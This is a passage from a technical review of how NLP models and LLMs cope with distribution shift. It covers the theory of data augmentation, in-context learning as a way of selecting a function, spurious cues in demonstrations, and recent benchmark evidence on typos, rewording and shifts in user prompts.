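When only the second feature misleads, the unedited model is right because the first feature cancels it out. Editing the first feature removes this accidental correction, so the model gets these inputs wrong. The lowest score still rises across the columns, from −4 to −1 to 2. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group of inputs never falls as edits cover more spurious features, although accuracy on other groups can fall. In Joshi and He's toy model, by contrast, the harm came from robust features that the editors did not change.

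Image classifiers behave much as the theory predicts. In one test, Alavi added eight artificial cues, such as a colour tint and a border, to photographs of cats and dogs, then trained networks on edits that covered four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only uncovered cues were misleading. It dropped significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of these images and rose in none. The evidence from text is more limited but also favours broad coverage. A model trained on MNLI scored 59.0% on HANS with ordinary training, 62.3% to 62.8% with selected kinds of rewriting, and 64.7% with all 12 kinds.

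Ordinary augmentation should have weaker effects in both directions, because developers usually keep the original examples. In simulations where Alavi edited only half of the training inputs, the edited features kept some of their weight, and 35% of the predicted losses in accuracy occurred.

Mistakes in the edits also matter more when coverage is partial. In a test with photographs of birds, the networks relied on both the background and a watermark. Training on edits to the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. When 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with the wrong kind but kept the old label, that accuracy fell to 63.4%.

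More examples from the training source cannot replace suitable edits, because two causal models can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature remains reliable elsewhere. An edit that changes a feature and keeps the label provides the missing information, but only about that feature.

### Where the linear analogy stops

For a neural network f, Bishop's result holds only approximately and only for small noise:

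loss with noise ≈ clean loss + σ² · E[Σ (∂f/∂xⱼ)²], summed over the noised inputs

The penalty makes the network's output flatter around the training examples. The full expansion also contains a term with second derivatives, which Bishop removes by assuming plenty of data and a network flexible enough to learn the average answer for each input. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) drops the same term by assuming that the network fits its training points. Neither derivation covers text far from the training examples. Many edits to text, including single typos, are also too large for the approximation to hold.

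Classification changes the penalty as well. In logistic regression, it is approximately

(σ² / 2) · p(1 − p) · Σ wⱼ²

for an example to which the model gives a probability p of the positive label. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. A classifier can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, without reducing its weights.

The squared error in the two-feature example probably also overstates the harm to a classifier, because a classifier's prediction changes only when its score crosses a threshold. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) found that biases that could harm regression often did not change the number of classification errors.

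Augmentation can do harm even when the labels are correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a three-feature problem in which one linear rule gives the right answer for every original and perturbed example. The learned rule is the one that fits the training data with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Adding the perturbed examples changes which features the learned rule uses and can greatly increase its error on clean data.

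The most important difference between linear and deep models is that deep models learn their own features. A linear model can become robust to typos only by relying less on spelling, whereas a deep network can learn to represent "plcae" and "place" the same way. This may be why training on three prompt templates made Meng and colleagues' models robust to new templates without a similar trade-off.

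### OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy

Augmentation can still help by making a model better at the task in general, but the benefit then depends on how OOD accuracy varies with ID accuracy. Yuan and colleagues traced this relationship on BOSS by varying model size, training length, the number of training examples and the number of trainable weights. They found three typical curves.

A straight-line relationship between ID and OOD accuracy was the most common, appearing in sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and most of the toxicity tests. The line's slope was below 1, so each extra point of ID accuracy brought less than a point of OOD accuracy, and the gap widened as models improved. Fine-tuned models also have little ID accuracy left to gain. T5 already scored 91% on Amazon reviews, so a perfect score would add only 9 points. FreeLB's small gains on both ID and OOD data fit this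 pattern.

In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly at first as ID scores improved, but after a turning point a small ID improvement brought a large OOD one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn spurious correlations, which help on SQuAD but hardly at all elsewhere, and acquire more general knowledge of the task later in training.

For NLI, the curve was mainly V-shaped, with OOD accuracy falling before it rose. The proposed explanation is that the data contain a distractor task, such as detecting word overlap between premise and hypothesis. A moderately capable model does this task better than a weak one, which lowers its OOD accuracy, while a stronger model can ignore the distractor. On ANLI, however, the whole curve lies between roughly 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so it is weak evidence about how models learn inference.

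A fourth pattern appeared on AdvCivil, where accuracy fell steadily as accuracy on Civil Comments rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models rely more on spurious features as they train, and that the adversarial edits remove those features while keeping the meaning. The mix of labels could also explain the drop. The scores of some prompted models suggest that most texts in Civil Comments are harmless and most in AdvCivil are toxic. A model that learned to call nearly everything harmless would therefore gain accuracy on Civil Comments and lose it on AdvCivil, whatever features it used.

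None of these explanations is based on directly measuring the features that the models used. But the curves do show why a remedy that improves general skill can have effects that vary so much by dataset. The same ID gain might bring a small improvement on tweets, a large one on difficult questions, or a loss on hard inference pairs.

### Demonstrations as a way to select a function

Demonstrations cannot change an LLM's weights, so they work only through what the model already learned. Wies and colleagues proved that a model can identify a task from demonstrations, but their proof assumes that the task was one component of the pretraining mixture, so it gives no guarantee for tasks outside that mixture. It also assumes that no task or token was too rare, that the tasks are distinguishable, and that neighbouring examples in the prompt are nearly independent.

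Wang and colleagues examined that case by training GPT-2 models from scratch on numerical examples with 20 inputs each. They trained one model only on linear functions, one only on quadratic functions and one only on small neural networks, then gave each model demonstrations of a different kind of function. With enough demonstrations, each model's error approached that of a function from its own pretraining class fitted directly to them. For example, the model trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic functions as a linear fit would. Its error also peaked when the number of demonstrations equalled the number of inputs, as is known to happen in linear regression.

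On four new kinds of function, a model trained on all three classes did about as well as the best single-class model. It seems to have selected the most suitable class from its training.

New labels were easier to learn than new functions. GPT-2 could use labels it had never seen if it had trained on many different labels, because it could find a similar example in the prompt and copy that example's label. This worked only when the rule behind the labels was linear, as in training. When the rule was quadratic, the model failed even though the correct labels appeared in the prompt.

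The theorem in the same paper describes how the choice is made in an idealised model. Each pretraining task has normally distributed inputs and a noisy linear function, and the model has learned the mixture of tasks perfectly. Its prediction is a weighted average over the tasks. For two tasks α and β with initial weights π_α and π_β, the ratio after the demonstrations is

π̃_α / π̃_β = (π_α / π_β) · exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w)

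Ψ_μ depends on the inputs and, with many demonstrations, favours the task whose usual inputs are closer to those in the prompt. Ψ_w depends on the answers. Wang and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about the demonstrations, Ψ_w is non-negative when α's function fits them better than β's does.

The two terms can conflict. Suppose the tasks start with equal weight, the inputs favour α (Ψ_μ = 1) and the answers favour β (Ψ_w = −0.5). The ratio is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so α gets 62% of the weight even though β fits the answers better. This resembles contextual evidence shift, in which correct demonstrations lead a model to expect the wrong kind of text. The theorem establishes only the direction of each effect, so it does not guarantee that the better-fitting function will dominate.

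### When in-context learning reaches new functions

Selecting among known functions is less restrictive if a model can also combine them. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, prove that a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention can do this. Each task is a linear function y = w·x plus label noise of variance σ², and the model has to infer w from the demonstrations. The distribution of w may change between training and test, but the inputs always come from the same normal distribution.

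Suppose every training task uses only the first of two features. The best model for these tasks ignores the second feature, so it fails on test tasks that depend on that feature. If some training tasks use only the first feature and others only the second, the best model has to keep track of both. It can then handle a function that combines them, even though no training task did.

In the general result, the weights of each task lie in a subspace with r dimensions. If all the training tasks come from one subspace and the test tasks from another at an angle θ to it, the error with unlimited demonstrations is

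r · sin²θ + σ²

For r = 5 and no label noise, the error is 1.25 at 30 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees. A model that always predicted zero would also have an error of 5. More demonstrations cannot reduce the error at either angle.

If the training tasks instead come from two perpendicular subspaces in equal shares, the error is below σ² + δ at every angle between them, provided that the prompts are long enough. Let n be the number of demonstrations in each training prompt and m the number at test time. The condition is

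m ≥ n > (2(r + σ²) + 1) · (r/δ − 1)

With r = 5, no label noise and δ = 0.5, more than 99 demonstrations are enough. Kwon and colleagues extended the proof to more than two subspaces and found the same pattern in a small GPT-2 model, including for cosine functions and polynomials.

These results fit Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments if models can combine functions within one class but not reliably across classes. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yadlowsky and colleagues in which transformers struggled with weighted combinations of functions from different classes.

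The theorem also covers shifts in which the function that produces the answers changes and the inputs stay the same, unlike most shifts that users face. When a classifier trained on reviews is applied to tweets, for example, it is usually the inputs that change. According to Kwon and colleagues, earlier theoretical work found that linear attention performs poorly when the inputs shift.

### Spurious features in the demonstrations

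If a cue agrees with the label in nearly every demonstration, the prompt contains little evidence against relying on it. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, 2024) tested whether a model could be trained to ignore such cues anyway. They trained an 80-million-parameter transformer from scratch on sequences of labelled examples, mostly image embeddings. In their main dataset, Waterbirds, the model must distinguish water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the type of bird.

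With standard training, the model memorised the task and did not use the demonstrations, so its worst-group accuracy was about the same with 2 demonstrations as with 512. It was also less accurate on birds with an unusual background.

Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the order of the embedding's dimensions in each sequence so that the model could no longer memorise a fixed rule. They also drew the queries from a balanced set in which the background did not predict the bird, so relying on the background led to errors. The new model had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training and GroupDRO, a method that minimises the worst group's loss, at almost all prompt lengths. Both problems, and the benefit of the changes, also appeared in a natural language inference (NLI) test in which negation words predicted "contradiction".

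The model had learned to ignore one particular cue. Adding a much stronger background signal to the embeddings made it classify every bird with a typical background correctly and every bird with an unusual one incorrectly. Training on many synthetic tasks with different spurious features helped more broadly, and the resulting model worked on Waterbirds without being trained on it. But it withstood the added signal only up to about 40% of the average embedding size. As with augmentation, protection depended on the range of spurious features in the training data.

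The method requires someone to label the spurious features during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested mainly one model size and, in the synthetic tasks, one way of inserting a spurious feature, so their results do not show how a pretrained LLM treats spurious features in a prompt.

### A bound on tolerable shift

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, relate the shift that a model can tolerate to its size and the number of demonstrations. They again study linear attention on linear tasks with normally distributed weights, and assume perfect pretraining. An adversary may change the distribution of tasks by up to a distance ρ. The worst-case error is then at most

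error without the shift + C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ² / √N + a term of order 1/N

Here d is the number of inputs, N is the number of demonstrations, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The capacity m is the size of the vectors in each attention head, the part of a transformer that relates one position in the text to others. Quadrupling m halves the second term. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shift a model can tolerate grows with √m and the number of extra demonstrations needed grows with ρ².

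They checked the key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but the role of m depends on an assumption that larger heads make predictions less sensitive to changes in the task. In their first lemma, the ideal model performs ridge regression, whose formula does not contain m. The bound also implies that demonstrations help less than they conclude. If ρ doubles, keeping the third term constant takes 16 times as many demonstrations, and adding more never reduces the second term. In their simulations, however, the number of extra demonstrations grew roughly with ρ², at about 1,195 · ρ² for the smallest model and 675 · ρ² for the largest.

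### From small models to LLMs

Each of these proofs describes a model simple enough to analyse. Augmentation certainly shifts weight from edited features to unedited ones in the two-feature example, but this shift is only inferred for BERT or an LLM. The closest direct evidence comes from Alavi's image networks, whose outputs barely responded to the cues the edits covered but responded strongly to the other cues. For text, the main evidence is that accuracy often falls on edits absent from training, though that drop could have other causes.

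The idea that demonstrations select a function is harder to test in an LLM, because nobody outside its developer knows exactly which functions it has learned. LLMs have solved artificial tasks that seem new, but Wang and colleagues reply that the training data may have contained similar ones. That is plausible, but it means almost any success could count as selection.

One study tested Llama-3-8B on a task it was very unlikely to have seen, in which a random linear rule assigned words to ten labels. Accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. The model did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the word and repeat its label. The random-rule task can be learned, since a GPT-2 model trained on it did well. In another test, the demonstrations showed answers spelled backwards, such as "evitisop" for "positive". Llama-3-8B more often reversed the word in the question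 instead of the answer, probably because that operation was more familiar.

A third experiment used sentences that could be sorted by sentiment, type or location, with meaningless strings as labels. With more demonstrations, the LLM increasingly followed the intended criterion. This is the result expected from selection, since all three criteria are familiar. Kwon and colleagues suggest that diverse pretraining gives LLMs a wide range of functions to combine, but they tested this only in small models trained on mathematical functions.

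Zhang and colleagues tested their capacity bound on 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They reversed a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations and recorded the largest share at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight demonstrations, this threshold was 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 for the one with 1.5 billion, and 0.59 for the one with 3 billion. With four demonstrations, however, the 3-billion model had a slightly higher threshold than the 7-billion one.

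Reversed labels are wrong answers rather than text from a new source, so the test is only loosely related to the theorem. Thresholds above 0.5 are also outside the reported test range. If a model does stay 70% accurate when most of the labels are wrong, it is relying on what it learned in pretraining and largely ignoring the demonstrations.

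## Do larger and newer models still need these remedies?

The strongest LLMs now lose little accuracy to typos and rewording, so they need these remedies much less than small classifiers do. Size alone does not explain the improvement, since among open models of up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones have often been no more robust than smaller ones. Some of the apparent progress also comes from old tests whose shifts were mild.

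### Larger fine-tuned models before 2024

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* tested over 20 models to see whether scale had solved the problem of distribution shift. The researchers fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and prompted several others. They drew 101 usable pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022.

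On 14 of the OOD pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on its training source and lost no more than 3 points on the new source. A small model met this standard on most of the 14. Losses were still larger on nearly all the pairs for claim verification and paraphrase identification. In reading comprehension, no model both scored above 90 F1 on its training source and did about as well on a new one.

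Many challenge sets also remained hard. The researchers reported the best result on each set among models with at least 85% ID accuracy. For sentiment, the best model scored 94.5% on counterfactually edited reviews. But for NLI, the best scores on the three rounds of ANLI were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%. HANS scores ranged by category from 98.9% on pairs that merely share words to 70.3% on pairs where the hypothesis copies a stretch of the premise. Better training data seemed to help on HANS. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on WANLI showed no large drop on any HANS category, though it scored only 78.3% on WANLI itself.

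The researchers then used CheckList, a set of simple tests for skills such as handling synonyms, negation and the order of events. All 19 models scored above 89% at recognising duplicate questions on the standard test, but each scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the 53 CheckList tests. Larger models usually did better, but on several tests accuracy fell by 10% from one model size to the next. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and Tülu 2, did no better than T5 with 11 billion.

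Contrast sets resemble counterfactually augmented data, but researchers use them for testing. Each set contains nearly identical examples, often with different answers, and a model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets every example right. Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters did much worse by this standard than on the original examples alone, even with eight demonstrations in the prompt. Adding written explanations to the demonstrations did not improve its consistency on any dataset.

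### Overstated attacks

The same study found that researchers had exaggerated how easily small edits fool a model. The usual success rate includes every edit that changes a correct prediction, even if the edit also changes the correct label. For three of the five attack programs tested on MNLI, GPT-4 judged that about 40% of edits changed the correct label, though an estimated 10% to 20% of its judgments were wrong.

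A fairer count of successful attacks includes only edits that preserve the label and that a simple detector does not flag. By this count, the success rate of one attack on GPT-2 XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. This is an extreme case, because the detector had been trained on edits from the same attack program.

The detector also uses perturbed examples differently. It was a BERT model trained to distinguish edited text from ordinary text, and on MNLI it caught 40% to 84% of the edits from three attack programs it had not trained on. A fourth program evaded it more often. The detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI examples. Detection therefore transferred between kinds of edit better than augmentation usually does, but a detector only identifies suspicious inputs, and the developer must still decide how to answer them.

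### Typos and altered options in open models

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The study dates from September 2026, but the models are older. It introduced typos, doubled letters or missing letters into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions.

On MMLU, accuracy fell as the share of altered words rose. Phi-3.5-mini lost the most, 10.6% with typos and 8.85% with missing letters. On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, Phi-4, the biggest model in the study, lost the most, 9.79% with typos and 7.28% with missing letters, while some smaller models gained slightly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, Gemma 2 2B stayed close to its original accuracy even with half the words altered. A small model that gets few hard questions right has little accuracy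 to lose, which may explain some of these results.

Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between size and robustness. They suggest that the Phi models did badly because their training relied on synthetic data and filtered web text, which contain few typos. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the wider evidence that models perform best on the kinds of text they were trained on.

Changing the answer options lowered performance more than misspelling the question. On most benchmarks, performance fell most when "None of these" replaced the correct option and so became the right answer. This edit changes the reasoning as well as the wording, since the model has to reject every other option. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, altering the instructions lowered performance by an average of 2.85%, and instruction-tuned models lost less than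 base models. The study used demonstrations only on MMLU-Pro and did not compare them with zero-shot prompts, so it does not show whether they would have helped.

### Changes in what users ask

Deployed models also face shifts that nobody designed. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies these shifts using WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. The paper divides the English prompts by period, user location, and user group, with groups based on how early users arrived and how often they wrote.

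They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on prompts and responses from one part of the data and tested them on prompts from another. In each of 192 settings, GPT-4o compared this shifted model's responses to 100 prompts with those of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the shifted model lost, won and tied. MAUVE measures how similar the training and test prompts are, and random samples of the whole collection score about 0.96.

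| Shift | Model | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 43.9 | 39.9 | 13.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 44.1 | 35.5 | 17.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.55 | 45.1 | 35.7 | 16.3 |
| Other user group | Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 84.7 | 2.0 | 11.7 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 87.8 | 1.7 | 8.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.62 | 89.2 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| Other location | Llama 3 8B | 0.05 | 87.8 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
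| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.05 | 88.5 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.05 | 88.3 | 1.1 | 8.7 |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise the results as a 73% average loss, meaning that the oracle gave the better response in 73% of comparisons, not that accuracy fell by 73%. Like the target drop, this figure measures performance relative to a model trained on the target domain, so a response can be worse than the oracle's and still be useful.

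The effect of time was modest. Models trained on earlier prompts lost about 44% of comparisons and won 37%, and they did worse as the delay grew. The gap was small partly because the oracle's training data covered the early months as well as the later ones, whereas for user groups and locations, the two training sets came from entirely different people.

The losses for user groups are surprisingly large, given that the groups' prompts were more similar by MAUVE than prompts from different periods. Templates may be one cause. Frequent users often repeated an instruction with small changes, so an oracle could have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Language may have contributed to the differences between locations, because one representative prompt from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English.

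Doubling the size of Qwen2.5 to 14 billion parameters did not reduce the advantage of training on the right users' prompts. However, each model was compared with an oracle of its own size trained on those prompts, so the larger model may still have given better answers than the smaller one.

### Rewording in the newest models

Newer LLMs are generally less sensitive to details of the prompt. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of winning 20 game tokens. They varied the sure payment from 5 to 15 tokens to estimate the amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. Changing the order of the options or the format of the answer should not affect this amount.

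Across 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the estimate generally varied less in newer and larger models, although the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 broke the pattern. Mikaelson and colleagues then gave four leading models 37 rewordings of the prompt. Leaving out the most extreme fifth of the results, the estimate moved by at most 0.004 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, but by 0.86 for Claude Opus 5. Reversing the order of the options moved it by 0.95 tokens for Opus 5 and had no effect on the other three. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but higher figures mean more variation.)

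The experiment measured models' choices, not their accuracy. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the stability of these choices to newer models' tendency to calculate the expected value, which is 10 tokens however the question is worded. This stability may not extend to questions that a model cannot answer by calculation.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of factual questions about current Australian clinical policy, found more variation. In July 2026, ten models answered paraphrased questions consistently between 67% and 93% of the time. The test had only 15 items, so the least consistent model changed its answer on five and the most consistent on one.

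### Repeated attempts at easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their scores fell to an average of 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family of variants at least once in four attempts and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

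This gap does not by itself show that the models are sensitive to rewording. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent. It would answer all four questions in a family correctly with a probability of

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

An accuracy of 97% therefore falls to 88.5% even if changing the question makes no difference. The consistent score still matters to anyone who runs a model unattended, because an occasional random error can be as harmful as a predictable one.

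Most of the errors also had little to do with shifts in text. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the questions were not a random sample of easy tasks.

### Shifts that old tests miss

High accuracy on an old out-of-distribution test can mean that the shift no longer hurts performance, or that the test contains little shift for the model. The test may always have resembled the training data. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* reports that models trained on MNLI did well on SNLI but struggled on DNLI, another inference dataset. An LLM may also have seen the test questions, or reworded copies of them, in pretraining.

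New versions of old questions can help separate these explanations. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numbers in arithmetic word problems with other small numbers and recalculates the answers. A problem about 48 items and half as many again might use 36 instead of 48. The steps of the solution stay the same, but a memorised answer to the original is now wrong.

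When the numbers in the problems were changed, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B mostly stayed near or above 98% accuracy on MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of short, regular problems. This suggests that such changes no longer cause errors on problems of this kind. On GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps, accuracy fell by 12.2 to 25.8 points, a weakness that the original questions had not revealed.

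The reported GSM8K drops are probably somewhat too large. Barker and colleagues altered only problems that a model had already solved, so chance errors could only lower the score. Their automatic procedure may also make more mistakes on longer problems, despite several checks. Even so, all three models are large and recent, and a developer who looked only at their scores on the original questions would have overestimated their reliability.

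Some newer evaluations build in variation. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), for example, uses six benchmarks and tests questions in a median of 7 to 10 wordings each.

### Which models still benefit

Small classifiers still have the most to gain from added training data, and they remain attractive because they cost far less to run than LLMs. Expected typos and disguised words are worth including in the training data. LLM-written examples from new domains can also help, especially with the smallest models. A developer who still uses BERT may gain more by first switching to a better-pretrained encoder.

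Mid-sized open models fall between small and large ones in their need for these remedies. Fine-tuning on several prompt templates made Llama 3.1 8B more robust to new ones, and the WildChat results suggest that real prompts from a new group of users are worth collecting. Demonstrations are riskier at this size, since edited ones sharply lowered the accuracy of some models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Developers can check for this by comparing any set of demonstrations with a plain instruction on text from the new source.

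The strongest LLMs need both remedies less for ordinary text classification. Even editing every demonstration barely affected the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models. Demonstrations are still useful for showing these models an unusual output format or an unfamiliar rule. Asking the model several times and taking a vote may help more with occasional random errors, though Kozodoi and colleagues found only a small gain from voting over paraphrases.

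A strong LLM needs current information when the correct answer has changed. In the July tests for *AusClinBench*, researchers could classify 153 wrong answers. Of these, 66% gave an Australian rule that had been replaced, and 22% gave a rule from a different country. Every model improved with live web search, reaching 84% to 95% accuracy. Misspelt training examples or demonstrations of older questions would not have supplied the new rules.
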